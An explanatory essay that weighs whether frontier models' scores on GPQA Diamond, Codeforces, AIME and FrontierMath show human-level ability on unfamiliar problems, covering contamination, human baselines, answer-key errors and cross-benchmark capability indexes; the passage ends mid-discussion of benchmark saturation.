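# Do high scores on GPQA, Codeforces, AIME and FrontierMath show human-level ability on new kinds of problem?

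## The four tests and the conclusion drawn from them

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced a language model named o3 and showed its scores on several benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers use benchmarks to compare AI models. On four of them o3 did clearly better than the models before it:

- 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (OpenAI's previous model, o1, had 78.0%)
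- a rating of 2727 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests (o1 had 1891)
- 96.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition (o1 had 83.3%)
- 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of research-style mathematics problems (the previous best was about 2%)

The software developer Willison copied the GPQA, Codeforces and AIME figures from OpenAI's slides into *Live blog* (2024) during the broadcast. The FrontierMath figures come from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024).

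Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that turn out well.

The broadcast made only modest claims about what the scores meant. Willison noticed that the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) came up only in the name of a benchmark. The debate since then has been over whether such scores show that a model can match people on problems unlike those it trained on. It remains unsettled, even though newer models have little room left to improve on any of the four tests.

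### GPQA Diamond

David Rein and seven co-authors built GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) at the end of 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as a set of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists so that a web search would not give the answer away. Experts in the field got 65% right, while skilled people from outside it got 34%, even with access to the web and an average of more than half an hour per question. The Diamond subset keeps 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. Random guessing scores 25% on average, and GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out.

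A short script marks GPQA. It shuffles the options, tells the model to finish with a letter and compares that letter with the key. The questions and the key are in a public file. OpenAI's staff showed the file's web address during the o3 broadcast, in a prompt that asked a smaller model to write its own GPQA test.

By September 2026 the top score on GPQA Diamond was 96.0%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports for the model of that name. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, an independent run, reports 96.3% for the same model. OpenAI's launch page also lists five other recent models, all between 92.6% and 95.3%, so the best and worst of the six are about seven questions apart. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates strong models. Models with similar scores on it can still differ widely on other tests. Google's Gemini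 3.8 Flash trails GPT-6 Astra by 0.7 points on GPQA Diamond, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which consists of command-line tasks, the same page lists Gemini at 19.1% and Astra at 57.9%.

Vals AI states on its *GPQA Diamond* page that it no longer runs the test on new models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used GPQA as its main example of an obsolete format in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026).

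### The AIME

The Mathematical Association of America sets the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) for high-school students who did well in an earlier round. Contestants have three hours to solve 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The exam has two versions each year, so an AI test such as the UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026* uses 30 problems and checks only whether the final number matches. On a 30-problem set, o3's score of 96.7% means 29 right answers.

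In the first problem of the first 2024 AIME paper, Aya walks nine kilometres and stops at a coffee shop for a fixed number of minutes. At one steady speed, the outing takes four hours, including the stop. If she walks two kilometres an hour faster, it takes two hours and 24 minutes. The solver must find how many minutes it takes if she walks half a kilometre an hour faster than her original speed. Her original speed is 2.5 kilometres an hour and the stop lasts 24 minutes, so the answer is 204. The last problems on a paper are far harder, but they also consist of a short text and one number to find.

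AIME problems and worked solutions circulate online soon after the exam, so the 2024 problems had been public for about ten months when OpenAI announced o3. The exam has new problems each year, which partly offsets this because models can be tested on them before they enter any training data. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100% on AIME 2025 without tools. Vals AI has since archived its *AIME* page too, where the top score was 98.13% in April 2026.

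### Codeforces and other programming contests

Codeforces is a website that holds frequent live contests, not a fixed set of questions. *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains how a contest runs. Contestants get a couple of hours to solve a series of problems of rising difficulty. For each problem they write a program, which an automatic judge runs against hidden test cases under limits on time and memory. The judge returns little beyond a pass or a type of failure, and a correct program earns more points the sooner the contestant submits it. Results count toward a rating that works much like a chess rating. The problems stay on the site afterwards for anyone to read.

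Developers usually rate a model by testing it on problems from past contests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) used contests from December 2023 and 2024 in the division for stronger players. All of them were later than the model's training data, and OpenAI searched that data for copies of the problems. An early version of o3 reached a rating of 2724 on these contests, at the 99.8th percentile of competitors.

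Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports a Codeforces rating of 3455 on past problems, which Li and colleagues equate with eighth place in the world. Their own system, GrandCode, then entered three live Codeforces rounds in March 2026 and came first in all three. However, two of the rounds were in the division for lower-rated players. Codeforces also forbids AI-written entries, so the team held back its full set of answers until the human contestants had nearly finished.

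Stronger evidence came in the summer, at the 2026 world finals of AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site. An OpenAI system with no internet access solved all five problems for 8,300 points, while the best human finalist scored 4,300. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, the system struggled for hours with two problems that an OpenAI researcher rated much harder than anything the team had seen from AtCoder. OpenAI sponsored the event, but the human finalists faced the same problems on the same day.

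Results at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the world programming contest for school pupils, show how quickly this changed. OpenAI's 2024 entry scored 213 out of 600 points and finished around the middle of the field. Its 2025 entry placed sixth against 330 people. In 2026, a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, while the best human scored 498.27. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes the system.

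### FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in late 2024. More than 70 mathematicians took part, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), and the problems were new. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The model may reason at length and run Python code. It then submits a small program that returns the answer, often an integer or a formula, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. Nobody grades the reasoning, so a correct guess from an incomplete argument scores the same as a proof.

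FrontierMath now has 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, which Epoch added after o3's announcement. Epoch has published only twelve. The rest are private, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to part of it. *Thinking Machines* reports that at the time of the o3 result, OpenAI held nearly all the problems and solutions, with 50 kept back for independent testing, and had verbally agreed not to train on the material it held.

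Professors and postdocs wrote each problem in FrontierMath's Tier 4 as a short research project. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch's description of the tier, "with some potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades". In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 14.6% on it. By May 2026 the system in *AI co-mathematician* had solved 23 of the 48 problems then private, in a test where Epoch's staff entered the problems and read off the answers themselves. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of the tier, or 40 of 41 private problems. Epoch revised the set in between, so the three figures aren't exactly comparable, but a revision can't account for a climb from 14.6% to 97.6% in nine months. o3's 25.2% isn't on the same scale because it came from the easier tiers.

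### New in what way?

Whether a problem is new to a model depends on the model's training distribution, which is the range of problems, formats and methods in its training data. A problem is in-distribution if it resembles that data and out-of-distribution if it doesn't. Resemblance is a matter of degree, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating it as yes-or-no, or from failing to distinguish three different ways a problem can be unfamiliar.

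Some problems are new only in their **numbers or wording**. If Aya travels by boat instead of walking, and the distances change, the text no longer matches anything in the training data, but the same two equations solve the problem. A model should do just as well on this version if it has learned the method, but will fail if it has only memorised the answer, 204.

A problem can be new because it requires a new method or a new combination of methods. It still looks like a competition problem, but the standard techniques fail, or work only when the solver combines two that no published solution has combined. The hardest problems in an AtCoder final are like this for most contestants. Outsiders can't easily confirm that a problem is new to a model in this way, because nobody can read all of its training data to check that the trick isn't there.

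A new type of task changes the whole set-up. The solver may have to discover the rules of a game by playing it, or decide which of a client's problems is worth solving, and there may be no agreed answer to check against.

All four tests contain many newly worded problems. Codeforces, AIME and FrontierMath also require some new combinations of methods, though how many is disputed. None of the four offers a new type of task to a model whose developer has trained it on competition problems and exam questions. In its piece on classic benchmarks, Epoch AI describes their tasks as text-only, easy to grade, and solvable by an expert within hours. The features that make such tasks easy to test with also suit them to reinforcement learning, which needs a quick way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

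### The inference, step by step

OpenAI came close to stating the disputed conclusion in December 2025. It wrote that the traits it saw in GPT-5.2, reliable reasoning through abstraction and generalisation across domains, show "not task-specific tricks, but broad, transferable reasoning skills". The same page reports scores on GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath. Nine months later, the company's president, Greg Brockman, went further at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left users to judge whether Astra qualifies.

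Sceptics can accept all the scores and still reject the conclusion that they show human-level ability on new kinds of problem. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) grants that mathematics benchmarks are difficult but finds it unclear how far they test reasoning, since memorisation, pattern-matching and shortcuts can also produce right answers. People who reject the inference often reject different steps, so it helps to write it out.

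1. The scores are accurate.
2. They match or beat the scores of people on the same tasks.
3. They come from an ability to work problems out, and not from recall of problems and answers in the training data.
4. That ability carries over to problems of other kinds.

Therefore the models have human-level ability on new kinds of problem.

Accuracy is the easiest of these to check, by running the tests again. When Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8%, compared with the 86.4% Google had reported, and one of Mistral's models scored higher than Mistral had reported. Both gaps are within the noise expected on a test of 198 questions. The evidence on FrontierMath is less clear. OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% for o3 in December 2024. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* records that nine months later, in Epoch's own results, no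 model had reached 25% and o3 was in fifth place. In June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed a large share of the problems. This is a reason to treat OpenAI's figure with care, but it doesn't make the 2026 scores doubtful.

A comparison between models and people depends on who the people were, how long they had and what they stood to gain. Live contests give the best evidence, because strong competitors who want to win work on the same problems as the models, in the same hours. The AtCoder and Olympiad results of 2026 put the comparison beyond reasonable doubt for competitive programming.

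The first serious disagreement is about recall. Contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in training data, is an obvious worry with a public file like GPQA's or a ten-month-old AIME paper. Researchers look for it by searching training data for overlaps with the tests, and by altering known problems to see whether accuracy falls. Live contests rule out the crudest form, since the 2026 Olympiad problems did not exist when Ginsburg's models were in training. A subtler form is still possible, because the training recipe for that system used 22,000 curated programming problems and its builders tuned the final version for this one competition. A model prepared this way has to work out each answer, but it may do so with methods it has practised thousands of times. Whether that counts as "an ability to work problems out" depends partly on how the phrase is defined, and the more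 important question is how far the ability extends to new kinds of problem.

However high the scores go, the four tests can't show whether a model would match people on other kinds of problem. It isn't enough for some of the ability to carry over. Human experts also get worse on unfamiliar tasks, so a model could lose a good deal there and still keep level with them, or lose only a little more than they do and fall behind. Measuring this takes tasks from outside the exam format, with people attempting the same ones where possible. Such tasks include puzzles and games with unfamiliar rules, previously unsolved mathematical problems, and professional work with no answer key. o3 did well on one set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, ARC-AGI-1, but the set's creator still doubted that o3 was AGI.

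## How the scores and their human comparisons were obtained

A headline score, whether a model's or a human's, doesn't show how the test was run. The o1 scores shown alongside o3's in December 2024, 83.3% on the AIME and 78.0% on GPQA Diamond, were both majority votes. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the model answered each question 64 times and only its most common answer counted. On a single attempt, which is all a student sitting the AIME gets, it averaged 74.4% on the AIME and 77.3% on GPQA Diamond. Voting therefore raised the AIME score by about nine points and the GPQA Diamond score by less than one.

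### GPQA: who the experts were

Two specialists in the question's field and three skilled people from other fields attempted each GPQA question. The specialists had PhDs or were working towards them. Pay averaged almost $100 an hour, with large bonuses for right answers. A rough cost estimate in the GPQA paper allows 15 minutes for a specialist's attempt, less than half the average time the non-specialists took.

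The specialists' 65% is their accuracy on all the questions the builders collected, before any filtering. Artificial Analysis mistakenly attributes it to the Diamond subset. The 65% also understates how well the specialists did, because some of the questions were bad. The specialists disagreed with the answer key on the other 35% of questions, and the builders found from their comments that they had admitted or described a mistake in a quarter of those cases. That leaves up to 26% of questions with no answer that experts agreed on. If all of those were faulty, the specialists got about 88% of the sound questions right (65 out of 74).

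The original specialists can't serve as a baseline on Diamond, because their right answers decided which questions were included. (If one specialist made a demonstrable mistake, the other's right answer was enough.) A fair baseline needs different people, and OpenAI recruited some with PhDs for its o1 launch. They scored just under 70%, according to a news article quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of people tested or how long they had, but it lists o1's single-attempt scores as 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Physics accounted for most of o1's lead over the PhDs. OpenAI claimed only that o1 was better at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve".

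John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, tried five GPQA questions from different fields at a workshop, got four right, and concluded that the experts recruited for the benchmark were "very mediocre grad students". Someone with the outsiders' average of 34% would get four or more out of five about one time in 20, so the result is surprising. But it comes from one person answering five questions, and people who do badly are less likely to mention it. OpenAI's separately recruited PhDs also scored close to the original experts, so one unlucky batch of recruits is a poor explanation for the original score.

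Both groups could still have been weak for the same reason, since the builders found that people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs and little interest in extra income. Wentworth is probably right that the best specialists would score higher than 65% or 70%. That objection was strong against o1's 78% and is weaker against a model at 96%, though nobody has shown what a group of leading specialists would score if each worked within their own field for an hour a question.

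A model's score also depends on the test settings. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch AI's comparison of four popular software packages for running benchmarks. The packages differ in how they word the prompt and how random they let the model's answers be. One model's score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration, a gap nearly as wide as o1's lead over the PhDs.

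### Codeforces: how a model gets a rating

A Codeforces rating predicts who will finish ahead of whom. Mike Mirzayanov, who founded the site, based it closely on the Elo system used in chess. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, the chance that A places higher in a contest is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

For o3's announced rating of 2727 against a player rated 2400, the exponent is −327/400, and 10 to that power is about 0.15. The chance is therefore 1/1.15, or about 87%. It depends only on the difference between the two ratings. According to Codeforces, a lead of 200 points gives roughly a 75% chance and a lead of 400 roughly 90%.

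Before each round, Codeforces calculates each contestant's expected place by adding up the chances that each of the others will beat them, then adding one. The contestant known as tourist, rated 3503, had an expected place of about 1.7 before one round in the stronger division. After each round, Codeforces adjusts the ratings to fit the actual results better.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes how OpenAI simulated o3's Codeforces rating from 12 past contests. OpenAI calculated how many points o3 would have scored in each contest, found where that score would have placed it among the human participants, and then calculated the rating that best fit those placings.

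For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave the model the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed submissions. OpenAI used this score instead of one based on o3's real speed because a model can work on every problem at once. With enough computers, o3's real speed would have produced a higher rating.

OpenAI was more generous about repeated attempts. o3 wrote 1,162 programs for each problem, a trained scoring function ranked them, and OpenAI allowed ten submissions. A problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed all the tests. Human contestants can also resubmit, but during the contest they see results only from preliminary tests. OpenAI argues this makes little difference, because the preliminary tests in the stronger division are usually thorough and o3 seldom failed many times before it passed.

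The ranking step mattered more. o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems, and on 11 of those, ten programs picked at random would probably all have failed. On one problem from December 2023, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, and o3's first submission was one of them. Selection did even more for an earlier OpenAI system, a version of o1 with extra training on programming. With the same underlying model, its rating was 1807 without selection, 2092 once OpenAI threw out programs that failed the sample tests, and 2214 with the full selection method.

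The system that scored 2727 on Codeforces wrote more than a thousand programs and chose among them. Selecting this way isn't cheating, since people also throw away bad ideas before they submit anything, but a reader who sees the rating will picture a contestant who writes one program.

The rating also doesn't reflect how uneven o3's performance is. o3 failed a problem that Codeforces rates at 2000, well below its own level, with only one correct program in 1,162, yet it solved another rated at 3400. A person and a model with the same rating can have quite different strengths, which the rating formula doesn't account for. The rating also doesn't measure programming ability outside contests, where problems seldom come fully specified with a judge to check the solution.

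These results would have placed o3 among the top 200 active competitors, while the best humans solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered. Both figures date from late 2024, well before an OpenAI system beat every finalist at AtCoder.

### The AIME: a test with a low ceiling

A typical AIME entrant solves about five of the 15 problems, but OpenAI compared o1 with the top entrants. It reported that a score of 13.9 would place the model among the 500 best students in the United States, above the cutoff for the national olympiad. But o1 reached 13.9 only when OpenAI generated 1,000 answers per problem and used a learned scoring function to choose among them. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 11.1, and GPT-4o, an earlier model without the reasoning training, averaged 1.8.

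Students have an average of 12 minutes per problem on the AIME. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by someone who has helped select competition problems, argues that this affects what the exam can test. The main idea is almost always obvious to a solver who has seen enough similar problems, and the difficulty lies in doing the calculation correctly in time. A model doesn't tire or make sign errors under pressure the way a 17-year-old does, so part of its advantage may come from more careful calculation rather than better ideas.

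Later models with perfect scores have tied with the best students and can't do better than tie.

### FrontierMath: people against the model

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the three tiers behind o3's score as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student. About a quarter of the problems were in Tier 1, in the style of olympiads and undergraduate courses, half were at the level of graduate exams, and a quarter resembled early research. The most quoted remarks about the benchmark's difficulty, from the mathematician Terence Tao, were about the hardest quarter. A model could therefore score 25% without solving any research-style problem, although this doesn't show that o3 solved none.

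In 2025 Epoch AI held a contest to measure how well people do on FrontierMath. About 40 strong mathematics students and subject experts formed eight teams of four or five, and each team had four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 problems. The average team solved about 19% of them, and the teams together solved about 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, solved about 22%.

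The average team score understates human ability, because the contest allowed under 12 minutes of team time per problem, and a typical problem on the benchmark takes a specialist several hours. Wentworth had made a similar point about o3, arguing that people gain far more from an extra day on a hard problem than the model did. The combined score of 35% overstates human ability, because no single team scored that high, and pooling eight teams resembles giving a model eight attempts and keeping every success. Pooling does correct for gaps in a team's expertise, since a team without a number theorist will miss number theory problems that many mathematicians could do.

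Both figures are far below the scores of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4 in June 2026. Those scores come from a corrected set of problems, so they aren't strictly comparable with the contest results, but the model now clearly does much better than a team with an afternoon to work.

### Why o3 had two FrontierMath scores

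When Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in 2025, o3 scored about 10% on FrontierMath, well below the 25.2% that most reports had repeated from OpenAI's December chart. That chart had also shown a second bar for o3, at under 10%, so the lower score was less surprising than it seemed. A commenter from Epoch's side, writing under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, described the same pattern for the smaller o3-mini, which scored 11% in Epoch's run. The commenter didn't know what explained the higher scores but was fairly sure that the public couldn't get that performance from the model.

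Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers three possible explanations. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, which is the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it can remember and which tools it has. OpenAI may have let the model compute for longer. Or it may have tested the model on an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

The change of problems can explain only part of the gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 right answers. If the larger set contained the smaller one and o3 had failed every added problem, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or nearly 16%. The rest of the difference must come from how the two organisations ran the model, or from changes to the model before its release. More computation is plausibly part of the reason. In November 2025 Epoch AI let models process ten times as much text per problem, because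 newer models kept reaching the previous limit.

The 25% and 10% scores can both be accurate because they come from different set-ups. The mistake was to treat the higher score as that of the product people could later buy. Independent tests can also have faults. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4, connection errors affected eight of the 48 problems, and most of those counted as wrong answers. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies faults in the services through which testers reach a model as the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models.

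### What wrong answer keys do to a score

Epoch AI first estimated that about one in 20 FrontierMath problems had errors, based on a second review of some of them. When it published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. An AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third. The finished audit, a month later, found errors in 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12.

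Errors in the answer key limit how high a solver can score. If 10 of 100 keyed answers are wrong, a solver who gets everything right scores 90, the same as one who can't solve the hardest tenth. Guessing rarely works on FrontierMath, because the answer is usually a particular large number or formula. One of its public problems contained a misprint, and several models that correctly solved the problem as printed got no credit under Epoch's key.

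The audit found faults in 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. If correct solvers had lost the point on every faulty problem, the highest honest score on the old version would have been about 57%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, published before the audit, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro a score of 50% on those tiers, which may have been close to the highest score anyone could get. Some faults were probably harmless to some solvers, so 57% is a rough guide, but it matches the share of problems that the models Epoch had tested by the time of its 10% estimate had, between them, solved at least once. Epoch then judged about 20% of the benchmark to be probably out of reach, and many of those problems may have had the wrong answer on file.

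After the corrections, Epoch AI found that all the models scored higher but their rankings were similar. The faulty answer keys had lowered the models' scores, and presumably also those of the 2025 human teams, who worked from the uncorrected problems.

In multiple choice, by contrast, a solver who disagrees with a faulty GPQA key may still pick the keyed option, by elimination or by guessing what the question writer intended. The GPQA paper estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions have a sound answer, with the upper part of that range more likely. If the true share is below the 96% that models now score, the points above it measure the ability to predict question writers' mistakes, or knowledge of the published key.

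### What "human-level" can mean here

The four tests are good evidence that models outscore an average expert, if that means a qualified person willing to answer test questions for pay. On GPQA Diamond, the best models now score more than 25 points higher than such people. The recruits would have to be very unrepresentative to account for the whole gap.

Beating the best expert is a stronger claim, and only the live programming contests test it properly. FrontierMath can't test it on individual problems, because each problem's author knows the solution and a model can at best equal that person. A model can cover more fields than any one mathematician. This breadth is a real advantage, but people who hear "better than mathematicians" may take it to mean greater depth.

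A team is the natural human comparison for a system with that much breadth. Epoch's contest is the only one of these comparisons that used teams, and it gave them an afternoon. A fairer contest would let specialists choose problems in their own areas and spend days on them, as they would at work. Models might well win such a contest now, but the teams' 19% average from 2025 isn't evidence either way.

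Giving humans and models equal time favors whichever side works faster, which on short tasks is usually the model. Human competitors in the live contests have at least trained for the time limit, but no mathematician works under a limit of twelve minutes for a FrontierMath problem.

None of these comparisons holds cost equal. At the rates GPQA's builders paid, a specialist's 15 minutes on a question costs about $25, and Artificial Analysis now publishes each model's cost per question, so a comparison that accounts for cost would be easy to make on GPQA. It would be harder for o3's Codeforces rating because OpenAI reported the 1,162 programs per problem but not the cost of generating them.

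## The case that the scores show general problem-solving ability

In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (June 2024), egg syntax, a pseudonymous researcher on the forum LessWrong, suggested that language models might only appear to reason. The main evidence was that models did surprisingly badly on three kinds of task: a block-stacking puzzle, scheduling, and the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Four months later, in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), egg syntax judged that all three pieces of evidence had weakened. A reader had found many errors in the scheduling study, and o1-preview, an early release of o1, had done far better than older models on the block puzzle. On ARC-AGI-1, o1-preview scored 21.2%, well above GPT-4o's 9% but about level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

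The biggest change came on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver must list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. The best earlier model solved 57.6% of the standard puzzles, and o1-preview solved 97.8%. A harder version keeps the logic but replaces the vocabulary with unrelated words, so that nothing a model has read about blocks will help. Earlier models solved under 5% of these, and o1-preview solved 52.8%. The researchers who ran the test were well-known sceptics about language models.

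Replying to readers, egg syntax claimed only that o1-preview had overturned the best evidence that models can't do any general reasoning on new problems. The model would still make mistakes and fail at some steps, egg syntax said, but people are the standard of comparison, and they reason unevenly too. Hardly anyone can play seven-dimensional noughts and crosses in their head, and egg syntax argued that failing a task so unfamiliar to people shouldn't count against a model. One reader mentioned the Wason task, a short logic puzzle about cards that most people get wrong, though nobody concludes from it that people can't reason.

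The claim to test is that models have an uneven but general ability to solve problems, and that they handle unfamiliar ones about as well as people do. Developers support this claim by pointing to the range of tasks on which models do well. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists top results in research mathematics, cybersecurity, office work and unfamiliar games, and adds that the model has helped to solve open problems in mathematics.

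### One number for many tests

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, which we would not expect if high scores came from narrow skills. Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks and compared the rankings in pairs. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a field and 0.68 for pairs from different fields, such as mathematics and programming.

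This regularity is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method. It resembles a technique from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases past that point. Epoch illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

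| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch estimates a model's capability from its benchmark scores. Suppose a new model gets 59% on WeirdML, which is typical of a model with a capability of 150, and 48% on ARC-AGI, which is typical of one at 145. If both tests are equally noisy, the best single estimate is a little under 146. This is close to the ARC-AGI figure because ARC-AGI is the steeper test, meaning that a small change in capability makes a larger difference to the expected score. A model with the estimated capability should get about 50% on WeirdML, nine points below the new model's actual score.

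In practice nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores. A benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale o3 is at about 147, and Epoch calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch leaves out Codeforces ratings because the method needs scores between 0 and 1.

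The argument for generality depends on the prediction errors, such as the nine-point miss on WeirdML. If the benchmarks measured unrelated skills, predicting scores from one number per model would produce large errors across the table. Epoch AI's 2025 *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one number per model fit the scores very well. It also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. One such sum accounted for about half of that variation.

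Every benchmark Epoch listed had a positive weight in that sum. GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, had the largest, at 0.30. A mock version of the AIME had 0.28, and the easier tiers of FrontierMath had 0.25. Balrog, a set of games, had 0.27, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, had 0.23. GPQA Diamond is therefore among the best single indicators of how a model will do at games and programming. Memorising science questions can't explain this, because it wouldn't help with games or programming.

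### Why the tests agree

The correlation could have explanations other than general ability. Epoch AI points out that scores on different benchmarks correlate more when the models were released over a longer period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability among children aged six to sixteen. Epoch also had to fill in many missing scores using those of similar models before it looked for components, which may have strengthened the pattern.

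The more serious problem is that developers work on many skills at once. Epoch contrasts two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve all of them because customers want them and developers have the resources. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but they would be a good guide to tasks no developer had prepared for only in the deep one.

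Epoch found what it called weak evidence of the contingent world in a second, much weaker component, which was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the benefit hadn't fully carried over to mathematics. The gap has since shrunk. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that two recent Claude models' mathematics scores were within a point of their general index scores. This could be because general ability spread or because Anthropic put more work into mathematics.

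GPT-6 Astra had the opposite profile at its launch in September 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave it 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall (164) but higher in software engineering (167). Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics score of 170 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general index of 170. Astra's scores in the two fields are six points apart, which is about five months of progress at the recent rate. A gap of that size is only weak evidence against a general ability.

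But the index can't detect a weakness that all the models share. If every model were far worse at software than at mathematics by human standards, the index would give the software benchmarks higher difficulty values and could leave the models' capability values unchanged. Epoch also scales the two field indexes to rise at the same overall pace, so they can't show whether one field is progressing faster than the other.

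No score on the index corresponds to a human level of ability. Skilled people from outside the field do little better than guessing on GPQA, while most people find ARC-AGI-1's puzzles fairly easy. The models of late 2024 found GPQA easier than ARC-AGI-1, so no single ordering by difficulty fits both people and models. Lewis compares the index to IQ in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). The index measures a tendency to score well across benchmarks, and modelling assumptions determine how much a point is worth. A rise from 150 to 165 therefore doesn't measure how much closer a model has come to human ability on a new kind of task.

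The correlations are good evidence that models have not simply memorised each test. They are much weaker evidence about tasks outside the range that developers train for, since nearly all the models come from companies that train for similar skills.

### Secret problems

Private benchmarks are a more direct check on memorisation, because a model can't have memorised a problem that never reached its training data. FrontierMath's Tier 4 is nearly all private, yet models solved almost all of it within months. OpenAI's access to part of the benchmark makes its scores less convincing. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also solved most of the tier, and Anthropic is not reported to have had such access.

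Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for a wider pattern in 60 text benchmarks, including GPQA, AIME 2025 and FrontierMath. To measure saturation, they took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divided it by the gap's expected statistical error. Calling the result R, they calculated:

saturation index = e^(−R²)

An index near 1 means that the top five are practically tied, and the authors counted anything from 0.7 upwards as high. In their data the top five scores on GPQA Diamond ran from 82.9% to 87.7%. With 198 questions, their formula gives an error of about 13 points, so R is 0.36 and the index is 0.88. (Their table lists 564 questions for Diamond, which is too many, but that figure would still give 0.80.)

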